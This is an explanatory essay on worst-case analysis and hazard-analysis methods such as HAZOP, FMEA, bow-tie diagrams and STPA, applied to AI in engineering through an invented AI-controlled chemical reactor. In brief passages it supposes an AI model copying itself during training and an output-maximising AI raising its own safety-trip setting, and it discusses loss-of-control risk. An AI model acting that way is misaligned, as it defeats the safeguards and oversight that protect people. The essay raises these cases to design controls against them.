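# Worst-case analysis and preventive safety rules for AI in engineering practice

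## What worst-case analysis is and how it differs from estimating risk

In worst-case analysis, engineers pick the most severe accident they are prepared to take seriously, work out how it would unfold, and change the design or the rules for using it until that accident either cannot happen or does no harm. They do not first calculate how likely the accident is. In the main alternative, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts start by listing the ways a system could fail and estimating the likelihood and consequences of each. Engineers developed both approaches long before they had to apply them to artificial intelligence, and much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power.

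### Harm, hazard and risk

*Harm* is the loss to be avoided, such as an injury to a driver. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, also counts damage to property and the environment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm if conditions around it are bad enough. An airbag with a dead igniter is a hazard, though the driver may go years unharmed because the fault leads to injury only in a collision. This use of the word comes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for automated systems. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that it is useful because it focuses designers on states the system should never be in. Airbag designers can't prevent all collisions, but they can reduce the risk of a dead igniter.

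*Severity* is how bad the harm is. Haugen and Rausand use a five-step scale that runs, for people, from minor injury to several deaths. *Likelihood* is harder to determine. The philosopher Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that for a car already on the road, anyone can collect accident reports and count how often the airbag failed. A new model has no such reports, and the old model's record is a poor guide if the design has changed much, so the likelihood of airbag failure is then a matter of judgement.

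*Risk* here means a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is, as in the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. People use the word more loosely in ordinary speech, and Hansson distinguishes four common meanings: the unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and the average loss to expect from it.

Risk estimates usually multiply the probability of a loss by its size. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that if the loss is in money, the result is in euros per year. Hansson gives the example of an operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of another that kills one. The expected loss is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1, or 0.07 deaths. Expected losses are convenient because engineers can add them up across a whole plant, but they hide the difference between rare disasters and smaller, more likely accidents. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000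 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing ten both come to one expected death, though a person can have good moral reasons for treating them differently. People who want extra protection against rare disasters object to treating the two as equivalent.

### Three questions, one of them left out

The standard way to set out the difference between the two methods comes from a pair of risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that anyone who analyses a risk is answering three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

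R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They disliked the multiplication rule for the reason just given, and preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence. To see all the scenarios together, an analyst sorts them by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. If Hansson's two accidents cannot both happen, the chance of at least five deaths is 1% and the chance of at least one is 3%. Plotting such points for many scenarios produces a "risk curve", like those in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of American nuclear plants.

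In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick also define hazard as the same list without the probabilities, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. Their usage differs slightly from Leveson's. For them the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a large risk in a rowboat and a small one in the liner Queen Elizabeth. A worst-case analyst works with roughly this list. The analyst asks what can happen and how bad it would be, then looks for the largest damage without estimating how likely it is.

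The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has traditionally used deterministic analysis, which checks a design against chosen accidents. According to a white paper attached to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1999), this method explicitly addresses only two of the three questions, but probability is still "implied, but unquantified" in the choice of accidents. For example, nobody requires an airbag to protect a driver from a falling aircraft, because engineers have judged that accident too unlikely without calculating its probability. Worst-case analysis and risk estimation therefore both consider likelihood, but only risk estimation puts a number on it.

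### Why a worst case is always a choice

Haugen and Rausand use a gas leak as an example of an accident. Gas escapes from a pipe joint. The alarm sounds, but the shutdown system fails to cut the flow, and the gas ignites. The firefighting system puts the fire out within about an hour. Nobody is hurt, but the plant loses twenty days of production.

This scenario is easy to make worse. The firefighting system could also fail, a maintenance crew could be beside the joint, and the fire could reach a storage tank while the wind is blowing towards a town. Each addition makes the scenario harder to believe, but it remains possible. Haugen and Rausand therefore distinguish two terms. A "worst-case" scenario has the highest consequence that is physically possible, however unlikely, while a "worst credible" scenario is the worst one that analysts find plausible. Practical rules need a limit of the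 second kind, so from here on "worst-case scenario" will mean the most severe course of events that the analysts agree to design against.

In the 1950s, companies seeking permission to build nuclear reactors in the United States told their regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, what radiation dose the neighbours might receive in the "maximum credible accident". *Re-Submittal* (Parillo, 2019), a petition that an NRC engineer filed as an individual, defines this as an accident that would expose the public to at least as much radiation as any other that seemed credible within the plant's lifetime. Applicants generally assumed that much of the reactor core melted and released radioactive material into the containment building, but that the building held, leaking no faster than its design allowed. The same meltdown with a hole in the building would be worse, but applicants left it out because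 they did not consider it credible, without putting a figure on its likelihood.

The results depended a good deal on who did the judging. A 1959 commission report, which Parillo quotes, found wide variation in the size of the accidents that applicants assumed, and attributed it more to differences in engineering judgement than to differences between reactors. In 1962 the commission largely settled the matter with a rule that prescribed how much core damage to assume and what dose to accept. The commission acknowledged in the rule that more dangerous accidents were conceivable, though highly improbable, and partly for that reason required a minimum distance between reactors and large centres of population. Mounfield, writing about where to put nuclear plants, notes that the industry commonly used the phrase until the Chernobyl disaster, and that its meaning varied with the type of reactor.

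American environmental law shows what can go wrong when it is unclear where a worst-case analysis should stop. From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, required federal agencies to include a "worst case analysis" when they went ahead with a project despite important gaps in what they knew about its effects, and to indicate how probable the worst case was. In 1983 the council proposed applying the requirement only to effects above some threshold of probability. Critics replied that this would weaken the study of rare but severe effects, and the council withdrew the proposal. In 1986 it dropped the requirement altogether, explaining in the Federal Register that worst-case analysis "can breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to examine unlikely catastrophes, but only where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

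"Credible" means different things in these two cases. The reactor builders called an accident credible if it might plausibly happen while the plant was running, whereas the council used the word to describe the evidence. An event can meet one standard without meeting the other. The science on meteorite strikes is excellent, but there is almost no chance of one hitting a factory. A failure that nobody has yet observed in a new technology may be quite likely, even though there is hardly any evidence for it. Anyone who proposes to design AI against "credible" worst cases has to say which meaning they intend.

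### A verdict or a profile

Worst-case analysis also differs from risk estimation in its result, which is a pass or a fail. A worst-case requirement for the airbag might be that it must inflate in a head-on crash that cuts the battery cable at the first instant. Testers stage the crash and see whether the bag inflates. They make the conditions harsh, perhaps with an old igniter on a very cold day, reasoning that a design that works in those conditions will also work in milder ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same logic in nuclear power, where engineers check a plant against a short list of "design-basis accidents" and judge it safe or unsafe.

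A probabilistic analyst would try to list every way the airbag could fail to open and every way it could open when it should not. For a complex plant, the list may run to thousands of accident sequences. The analyst aims for realistic assumptions because pessimistic ones would distort comparisons between the entries. The result is a profile of how often to expect small and large losses and which faults contribute most. To judge whether the profile is acceptable, somebody must decide how much risk is tolerable and compare the two.

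A regulator learns very little from a pass about a crash that nobody put on the list. The profile can include that crash only if the analyst thought of it, and Kaplan and Garrick accept as valid the criticism that every such list is incomplete.

Either sort of result can serve as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides an overall claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, which may include tests, mathematical proofs or risk estimates. A careful developer also looks for "defeaters", the conditions under which the argument would fail. Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as a complete account of what could go wrong, because the people who write it are looking for enough evidence to support a conclusion and can leave whole classes of failure unexamined. They cite Leveson, who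 complains that people trying to show a system is safe tend to overlook contrary evidence, and who would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe.

### Where engineers meet AI

All these terms apply to AI, but what counts as "the system" depends on the setting. Often the AI is a component of a product or plant. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. According to Dobbe, federal investigators found that the automation could not identify a truck crossing its path, that Tesla had not designed it to, and that the car let its driver stop paying attention for long periods. The hazard came from combining a car that could not detect crossing traffic with a driver who was not watching for it. Dobbe suggests that Tesla should either have made such trucks detectable or restricted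 the vision system to situations where its errors could not create a hazard, a rule that can be written without knowing the accident rate.

Engineers may also use AI as a design tool, to size a beam, write control software or draft the list of hazards. The hazard is a wrong answer that reviewers miss and that ends up in something people build, so the worst case depends on what is being designed and how well reviewers check the AI's answers.

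Engineers working on a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, have to make the model itself safe. It has no single job or fixed surroundings. It may tutor a student and help someone else break into a computer network, and it may act on its own as well as answer questions. Touzet and colleagues observe that developers' public attempts to estimate the risk of such models mostly measure what the models can do. A high score on a hacking test is information about a hazard, but to estimate the risk, an analyst would also have to know who will use the model, against what target, and how much damage would follow.

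### Why AI reopened the argument

Failure data are scarce, which makes probabilities hard to estimate. Decision theorists use the word "risk" only for choices where the probabilities are known and call the rest "uncertainty". Hansson illustrates the distinction by comparing a roulette table, where the odds are known, with an unexplored jungle, where a traveller cannot say how likely a snakebite is and has not heard of some of the other animals. He thinks new technologies are usually closer to the jungle. Touzet and colleagues make a similar point about advanced AI, which has little accident history to draw on.

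Worst-case analysis is also hard to apply to these models because their internals are opaque. An engineer who certifies a cooling pipe can use physical laws to predict how it will behave under stress. Developers build a large AI model by fitting billions of numerical values to data rather than designing its internals part by part, so they have no blueprint for predicting how it will respond to a situation nobody has tried. They can run a test and record a pass, but it is much less clear what that pass implies about the next situation.

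Hansson's caution that old statistics mislead once a car's design has changed applies to nearly every new release of an AI system, and it applies to lists of worst cases as well. A list that engineers wrote for a chatbot that could only produce text will have gaps when the chatbot's successor can run programs and spend money.

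## How an imagined failure becomes a safety rule

Engineers in different industries turn an imagined accident into a written rule in roughly the same way, although the names of the steps vary. They decide what the system includes and which losses they will not accept. They then describe the system states that could lead to those losses, called hazards, and trace how each might arise. They restate each hazard as a constraint that prevents it, choose something to enforce the constraint, write it as a checkable rule, and name a person responsible for it.

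A hypothetical chemical plant makes the steps easier to follow. A pump slowly feeds a reactant into a vessel holding about five tonnes of solvent, and the reaction gives off 400 kilowatts of heat. Cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel and keeps it near 80 °C. An AI controller sets the water flow, and it uses less water than the old controller did because it has learned to anticipate changes in the feed. If the cooling stops while the feed continues, the vessel warms by about 2 °C a minute. At 130 °C the contents start to decompose, producing heat and gas faster than any equipment on the site can remove them.

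The plant also has two older safeguards. An automatic shut-off, called a temperature trip, closes the feed valve if the vessel gets too hot. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve lets vapour out before the vessel bursts.

### Boundary, losses and hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises analysts to draw the system boundary around everything the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant have some control over a release of radioactive material but none over the wind, so the wind is outside the boundary. The reactor's boundary should include the vessel, the cooling water, the AI, both safeguards, the operators and the people who update the AI's software.

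An analyst who draws the boundary around the AI model alone can miss hazards that depend on the people using it. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can remove the measurable bias from the model's outputs, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version.

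A loss can be anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, including lost money or a failed mission. An exercise in Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists two losses for a water-cooled reactor with a toxic catalyst: deaths from exposure to the chemical, and economic loss. The matching hazards are that the toxic chemical escapes and that the plant cannot make its product. Lost production belongs on a safety list because operators will soon find a way around a safety trip that frequently shuts down the plant.

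Leveson and Thomas test the wording of each hazard by asking whether it describes a state of the whole system that the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" fails because aircraft are meant to fly. "Pump failure" fails because it is one cause of a hazard, and analysts who start from a cause tend to overlook the others. They also discourage the word "unsafe", because it leaves out the condition the analyst is supposed to specify, and suggest merging hazards if the list grows beyond seven to ten. The analysis of the invented reactor can start with two hazards: the vessel gets hotter than 115 °C, or toxic vapour escapes into the open air.

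Analysts then turn the hazard into a constraint, mostly by reversing the sentence. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation", and the reactor's first hazard becomes "the vessel must stay at or below 115 °C". Analysts write a second kind of constraint for when the hazard happens anyway. For example, if two aircraft get too close, something must detect it and prevent a collision. They leave equipment out of both kinds, because an engineer who writes "install a collision-avoidance system" at this stage may never consider a better idea.

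### Ways of imagining how it could happen

Chemical engineers would probably begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A small team goes through the plant drawings one pipe at a time, takes a quantity such as flow or temperature, and applies a fixed list of guide words such as "none", "less", "more" and "reverse". For each combination that makes sense, the team writes down the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. Applying "none" to coolant flow gives the accident everyone expected, which a seized pump, a closed valve or an AI setting the flow to zero could cause.

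Applying "more" to cooling reveals a third hazard the team may not have expected, a build-up of unreacted material. Extra cooling slows the reaction, and below about 70 °C the pump adds reactant faster than the reaction consumes it. When the vessel warms up again, the surplus reacts all at once. The team therefore adds a third constraint for this hazard.

HAZOP is weaker at finding combinations of deviations, because the team considers one at a time. It also needs a quantity that can go up or down, such as the flow in a coolant pipe. It is hard to say what "more" or "less" would mean for a chatbot's advice.

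*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps of a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst works from a list of parts or functions and records how each could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. The analyst then scores severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10, and engineers deal first with the failures that have the highest product of the three scores. A high detection score usually means that the fault is hard to spot. A seized coolant pump might score 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and only 2 for detection, since everyone nearby hears it stop, which gives a product of 54. A thermometer stuck at 80 °C might score 9, 2 and 8, which gives 144, so engineers would deal with it before the pump.

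These scores reintroduce likelihood as a guess on a ten-point scale. Like expected losses, they can rank a catastrophe below a nuisance, since a catastrophe that scores 10, 1 and 1 has a product of 10, while a nuisance that scores 3, 3 and 3 has a product of 27. A worst-case analyst can keep the list of failures and ignore the products.

It is less clear how to apply FMEA to an AI model. A research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a large model's functions are spread through it without clear boundaries, so the analyst has no list of parts to start from. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI researchers more generally for borrowing FMEA and similar techniques without the processes that go with them, and without much thought about the kinds of risk the techniques were designed for.

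Analysts use a bow-tie diagram to check the safeguards against a failure that somebody has already thought of. They write the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then add the controls that should stop each cause from producing the event and each consequence from following it. This makes it easy to see a cause that has no control. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) work through the example of an AI model that copies itself during training. They put isolating the training computers from other networks on the left, and software that searches for stray copies on the right.

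Koessler and Schuett warn that the bow tie assumes simple chains of cause and effect, and that people often use it to write down what they already know. On the reactor's diagram, the coolant pump, the alarm and the trip might appear on separate lines and look independent, even though a single power cut would disable all three. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

The pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, needs no diagram. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly, and everyone writes down why. People will often say things in this exercise that would sound disloyal in an ordinary meeting. A technician at the reactor might describe a cause that no guide word would have produced, such as somebody connecting the trip to the AI's network so that the software team could watch it from home. But the method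 doesn't require the team to cover the whole plant, and the results depend on who takes part.

Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who advises companies on AI ethics, describes a version for managers in the book *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*. A team asks what its AI "nightmares" are, what resources it has to avoid them, and how to train people to use those resources. In an interview for People Managing People's *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down*, Blackman says that managers agree more easily about disasters than about what "fairness" means, and that engineers have long worked this way. Teams score each nightmare for likelihood as well as impact, so the method isn't purely worst-case.

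### STPA and the four kinds of unsafe command

Leveson and Thomas's handbook describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on the observation that some accidents happen even when every part works. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe whose landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for those legs. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. The engineers had not mentioned the false signal in the software's requirements. An FMEA of the lander would not have listed a broken part as the cause, because no part was broken.

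An STPA analyst therefore draws the system as a set of control loops. Each controller, human or machine, sends commands to something, receives feedback from it, and relies on an internal picture of its state that may be wrong. The analyst then goes through the commands one by one, looking for four ways in which each could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give the command when it is needed.
- The controller gives the command when it should not.
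- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or goes on too long.

For the reactor, the command is the AI's instruction to cool the vessel. The AI might leave the water at a trickle when the feed opens. It might cool the vessel below 70 °C in the middle of a batch. It might respond to the feed five minutes late, when the vessel could already be 10 °C hotter. Or it might stop cooling as soon as the feed ends, although the reactant still in the vessel can warm it by another 15 °C. The trip can't help in this last case because it only closes the feed valve, which is already shut.

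Next the analyst asks why the AI would do any of this. A stuck thermometer could give it the wrong temperature for the vessel. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes another possible cause, "bursting", which appeared in the self-adjusting controllers of the 1970s and 1980s. When a controller ran smoothly for a long time, the steady signals gave it too little information to keep its internal settings accurate. The settings drifted until the controller began to swing wildly. The swings supplied the missing information, and the controller settled down again. If the reactor's AI keeps adjusting itself on the job, a year of smooth running is weak evidence that it will not do the same. The analyst also looks for cases where the AI gives the right command and nothing happens, perhaps because the pump has failed.

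Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails too. So "the AI cuts the flow" stays on the list even though the trip guards against it.

STPA also misses some hazards. A control diagram leaves out physical layout, so it would not reveal that a fire at the pump could burn through the trip's cables. STPA can also take a lot of work, though Leveson and Thomas, its leading advocates, report that in every comparison with older techniques it found all the accident causes the others found and many more, in much less time and for much less money. Koessler and Schuett, who have no such stake in the method, call it very complex and recommend it less strongly than the bow tie. On a plant like this one, a sensible team would probably use HAZOP for the pipes and STPA for the AI.

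### Choosing a control

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard altogether. If they can't, they add a physical barrier, then monitoring that detects trouble and reacts to it, and they rely on a procedure only for what is left. This settled order reflects how much has to work when something goes wrong. If the company diluted the reactant until the heat of a whole batch could not bring the vessel to 115 °C, no equipment or person would have to respond. A relief valve has to open, and a trip needs a working thermometer, circuit and feed valve. A procedure needs a person who notices the problem, understands it and acts in time.

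Dilution would also halve the plant's output. If the company decides against it, as many would, the reactor will need controls from further down the order.

When an AI takes over a task, the easiest rule to write is that the operator should stay alert. This rule is weak, partly because operators have little reason to follow it when the task is automated. After the Williston crash, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel, yet investigators found that the car let people drive in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance. Dobbe draws on Leveson's principle that operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings, so reducing errors requires changing those surroundings.

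Leveson and Thomas describe a case at the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots pressed harder and for longer than they would in a real aircraft. The best response was to correct the software, rather than blame the pilots, train them or buy stronger pedals.

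Even an attentive operator may have nothing to notice. If the control-room screen shows the same thermometer reading that the AI uses, and the thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the operator will see 80 °C until the relief valve opens. The operator may also have no time to react. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) singles out commands with the wrong timing or duration as especially hard for people to correct, because an AI can act much faster than they can. Inspectors can't measure alertness, so nobody can tell whether a rule requiring it is working until an accident happens, and then the rule becomes a reason to blame the operator.

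A better rule gives the operator a signal, an action and a time limit. In the invented plant, an alarm with its own thermometer sounds at 88 °C, and the operator must stop the feed within three minutes. The vessel heats at 2 °C a minute, so it takes three and a half minutes to reach 95 °C, where the trip acts whether or not anyone has pressed the button. A supervisor can test whether operators meet the time limit with an unannounced drill.

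### The reactor's rules

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) presents a template for this step, in which a named controller "shall" or "shall not" give a certain command under a certain condition. "Shall" marks a binding requirement. A rule usually also needs a number to be checkable, and the reactor's numbers come from assuming the worst at each point.

Two metal stops on the water valve limit the coolant flow. The lower stop lets through 300 litres a minute, enough to hold the vessel below 85 °C at full feed on the hottest day of the year. The upper stop limits the flow to 900 litres a minute, too little to chill a normal batch below 70 °C. The stops work the same way whether the AI has a false temperature reading, a software fault or a case of bursting. They also cover the case where the AI stops cooling too soon, since it can no longer set the flow below 300 litres a minute. Limits written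 into the AI's own software would be cheaper, but the next update could remove them.

The trip matters because the stops do nothing if the pump fails. With the trip set at 95 °C, a thermometer that reads 2 °C too low lets the vessel reach 97 °C. A slow feed valve takes a minute to close and adds another 2 °C. The reactant already in the vessel adds 15 °C, bringing the total to 114 °C, just inside the limit. But the 15 °C holds only if the vessel has stayed warm enough to prevent a build-up of reactant, so the trip must also close the feed if the temperature falls to 70 °C.

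The AI must not be able to change the trip's settings. If it could, an AI that learned to maximise output might discover that a higher trip setting means fewer interruptions, and an intruder who broke into the AI's network could change the setting too. The AI and the trip also should not share a thermometer or a power supply, because one fault could then disable both.

For the relief valve, the worst-case scenario is that cooling stops completely, the feed stays fully open and the trip does not work. The valve opens at the pressure the solvent reaches at 115 °C. The solvent then boils, which carries heat away and stops the temperature from rising further as long as the vapour can escape. If each kilogram of solvent takes 400 kilojoules to boil, 400 kilowatts of heat produce one kilogram of vapour a second. A valve sized for losing half the cooling could release only half of that, so pressure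 and temperature would keep rising towards 130 °C. The vapour is toxic, so it has to go into a closed tank.

| Rule | How to check it | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The coolant valve shall pass at least 300 and at most 900 litres a minute with the pump running, whatever setting the AI sends. | Send the lowest and highest settings and measure the flow. | Process engineer |
| The trip shall close the feed valve within 60 seconds if its own thermometer reads 95 °C or more, or 70 °C or less. | Put the thermometer in a hot bath, then a cool one, and time the valve. | Instrument engineer |
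| The AI shall have no write access to the trip and shall share no thermometer, network or power supply with it. | Trace the wiring, and try to change the trip setting from the AI's account after every update. | Control-system security lead |
| The relief valve shall pass at least one kilogram of vapour a second into a closed tank. | Review the calculation after any change of recipe or feed rate, and test the valve every year. | Pressure-equipment engineer |
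| The operator shall stop the feed within three minutes of the 88 °C alarm. | Hold unannounced drills. | Shift supervisor |

Writing these rules did not require knowing how often accidents happen, though a probabilistic analyst would ask for that next. A real plant would need more rules, and its engineers would add a safety margin to every figure. They would also record which hazard each rule guards against, so that anyone who later wants to drop a rule can see why it was written.

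Constraints for frontier models are harder to turn into checkable rules. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to such models and derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The logic is the same as for the reactor, where an inspector can read a thermometer. But there is no agreed scale for comparing a model's capabilities with the strength of its safeguards, and the constraint can't become a checkable rule without one.

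### A wrong load in a design office

The same method works when AI is a design tool, though the accident may come years after the mistake. In another invented case, a structural engineer asks an AI tool to size the floor beams for a records archive. The tool uses a load of 3 kilonewtons per square metre, which is typical for offices, but rooms full of shelved paper need about 7.5. The rest of the calculation is correct, so a colleague who checks the arithmetic finds nothing wrong. In the worst case, nobody rechecks the load, the builder follows the drawing, and the floor collapses once the shelves are full.

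The system here includes the AI, the engineer, the checker and the software that releases drawings to the builder. The hazard is that the office issues a drawing with a beam too weak for its real load. The rule "Engineers must review AI output carefully" has the same faults as telling an operator to stay alert. Taking the choice of load away from the tool is better because it removes this particular error. The engineer picks the room's use from the building code, and the tool shall not run until that field is filled in.

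The office could add a second rule that the software shall not release a drawing until another engineer has estimated the load without seeing the first answer and the two answers agree to within 10%. The second engineer must not use the same AI tool, which might well repeat its mistake. The office's technical director could be responsible for both rules and test them by occasionally adding a wrong calculation to the queue.

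### Why AI teams seldom do this

Most of what researchers know about hazard analysis in AI companies comes from two sets of interviews published in 2022. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who handled the social and ethical risks of AI products. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, by Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, reports interviews with eight people who worked on complex systems or taught the subject. Only one described a formal process that the company used and tracked.

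Incentives came up in both studies. Product teams earn credit for launches, and one ethics analyst told Rismani and colleagues that risk work can delay a launch and brings in no revenue. Some companies had formal ethics reviews, but coverage was uneven where the reviews were optional. Martelaro and colleagues found formal hazard analysis mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Companies in other industries had a reason to avoid it, because a written record of a hazard may make it harder to deny responsibility later. That worry may have affected the study too. The researchers approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, to get eight interviews, and two of the eight asked to see the questions in advance so that they could get approval to talk.

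It was often unclear who was responsible for a check. A product manager wondered whether the research team or the product team should check that a shared set of test data was representative, and others said that the people who assessed a component might have no power to act on what they found.

Practitioners also complained about time and tools. They tracked hazards in spreadsheets, and one company knew of specialist software but would not pay for it. One person who had invented a hazard-analysis method said the company liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the schedule. Another said the job never ends because the product has changed by the time the review is finished. AI may ease some of this. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) notes that vendors of AI-powered safety analysis already advertise reductions of 60 to 80 percent in certification effort.

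*From Silos to Systems* (2024) suggests that hazard analysis should include time pressure as a possible cause of failure. One of its case studies traces a badly designed safety filter to an analyst who did not have time to review the data before launch. A team that lacks time for hazard analysis is therefore likely to miss the hazards this pressure creates.

The technology causes some of the difficulty. One research scientist said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which an STPA analyst needs before looking for unsafe commands. Several people asked how either FMEA or STPA could work for a language model with no single use. Developers may also have a narrower idea of what to look for. When asked about "AI safety", practitioners interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) talked about hallucinations, privacy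 leaks, bias and unreliable behaviour. Leveson and Thomas would class many of these as causes and ask what state of the larger system they lead to.

People in both studies thought the work was worth doing. Those who spoke to Rismani and colleagues liked the structure of FMEA and STPA, although they were not safety engineers and had heard only a five-minute introduction to each. One product manager said the methods were so different from the existing engineering culture that the company would need to hire a new type of person.

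These interviews involved few people and are four years old, so they are weak evidence of how frontier developers work now. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that those companies name their hazard-analysis method in their published safety frameworks so outsiders can judge it. A company without a method could start with a narrow trial of STPA, which someone who already works in system safety can learn in a few weeks.

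## The case for designing against the worst case

The engineers of the invented chemical plant could write their rules without knowing how often pumps fail. Structural, nuclear and aeronautical engineers have worked this way for generations, and people who favour worst-case design usually begin their argument with that record.

### Worst cases in ordinary engineering

The simplest example is the safety factor. A designer who uses a factor of 2 makes a bridge strong enough for twice the heaviest load it will carry in practice. In *Safe Design* (2006), Hansson traces the term to an engineering manual of 1858 and reports that in the 1860s a German railway engineer was recommending a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Engineers can add a fixed margin instead of multiplying, as air traffic controllers do when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Inherently safe design goes further and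 removes the danger, as when a builder uses fireproof materials instead of keeping flammable ones cool.

Nuclear regulators wrote the same principle into law. A *design-basis accident* is an accident, specified in advance, that a reactor's designers must show the plant can survive. The best known is the loss of cooling water, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* define to include a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. Designers must also assume that one more component fails, which is called a "single failure". If one event knocks out several components, that also counts as a single failure. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* has reviewers check that the plant could cope with a single failure in its own power supply after losing its connection to the grid.

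Suppose a nuclear plant has two diesel generators, either of which can run enough pumps to cool the core. The analyst assumes that the largest pipe snaps, the grid goes down and one diesel does not start. The plant passes because the other diesel is enough, unless both diesels depend on the same starting switch, in which case one broken switch would stop them both.

Because the rule is deterministic, engineers assume that a large pipe breaks and don't have to work out how often that happens. They do consider probability when they calculate how the accident would unfold. The emergency-cooling rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lets them use a realistic computer model if they allow for its errors, so that the plant very probably stays within its limits.

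Aircraft designers face a similar test. Under the eCFR's *§ 25.111 Takeoff path*, the manufacturer of an airliner must accelerate it along the runway to a set speed, cut the engine whose loss matters most, and leave it off for the rest of the take-off. From the moment the aircraft leaves the ground, its path must slope upwards at every point. The eCFR's *§ 25.121 Climb* requires that, once the wheels are up, a twin-engined airliner be able to gain at least 24 metres of height for every kilometre it travels on one engine. Before departure, pilots do a matching calculation that, according to Plane & Pilot's *To Go Or Not To Go*, assures them of enough runway to stop or get airborne even if an engine fails "at the worst possible moment".

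Flying is very safe, but that does not prove that the worst-case rules are the reason. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that all of them also use probability estimates.

### Why a safety factor covers more than bad luck

Hansson explains these practices as protection against uncertainty as well as known risk. Engineers expect a safety factor to cover five things: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, a flawed theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can help with loads and materials but are little help with the other three, because it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is wrong.

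Even for loads and materials, the probability of failure is hard to estimate, because serious failures come from rare extremes. Test data often fit two standard probability curves equally well, and those curves can give similar probabilities for ordinary values but very different ones for extreme values. Suppose a type of steel part has an average strength of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 15. Under either a normal or a lognormal curve, about a quarter of the parts will have a strength below 90. But about 1 part in 2,300 will be weaker than 50 under the normal curve, compared with about 1 in 400,000 under the lognormal. An engineer would have to test an enormous number of parts to find out which curve is right, so it is easier to make the part stronger.

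Hansson describes a related problem with health risks in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). As a rough rule, studies of human populations can reliably detect a danger only if it raises the rate of a disease by a tenth or more. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as lung cancer is around 10%, so a chemical that killed an extra 1 person in 100 might escape notice. Yet the most commonly proposed limits for acceptable risk are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is 1,000 times smaller than the risk that studies might miss, so a regulator who adopts that limit can't rely on the studies alone. One way to cover the gap is to set the permitted dose at a thousandth of the lowest dose at which studies could show harm.

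Independent barriers work on the same principle. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. Hansson says that by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, the whole series of barriers would be unnecessary. They are used because the copper may fail in a way nobody has thought of, and the clay might still hold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasons similarly about *defence in depth*, the use of several independent layers of protection. One of its documents gives the purpose as "applying deterministic principles to account for uncertainties".

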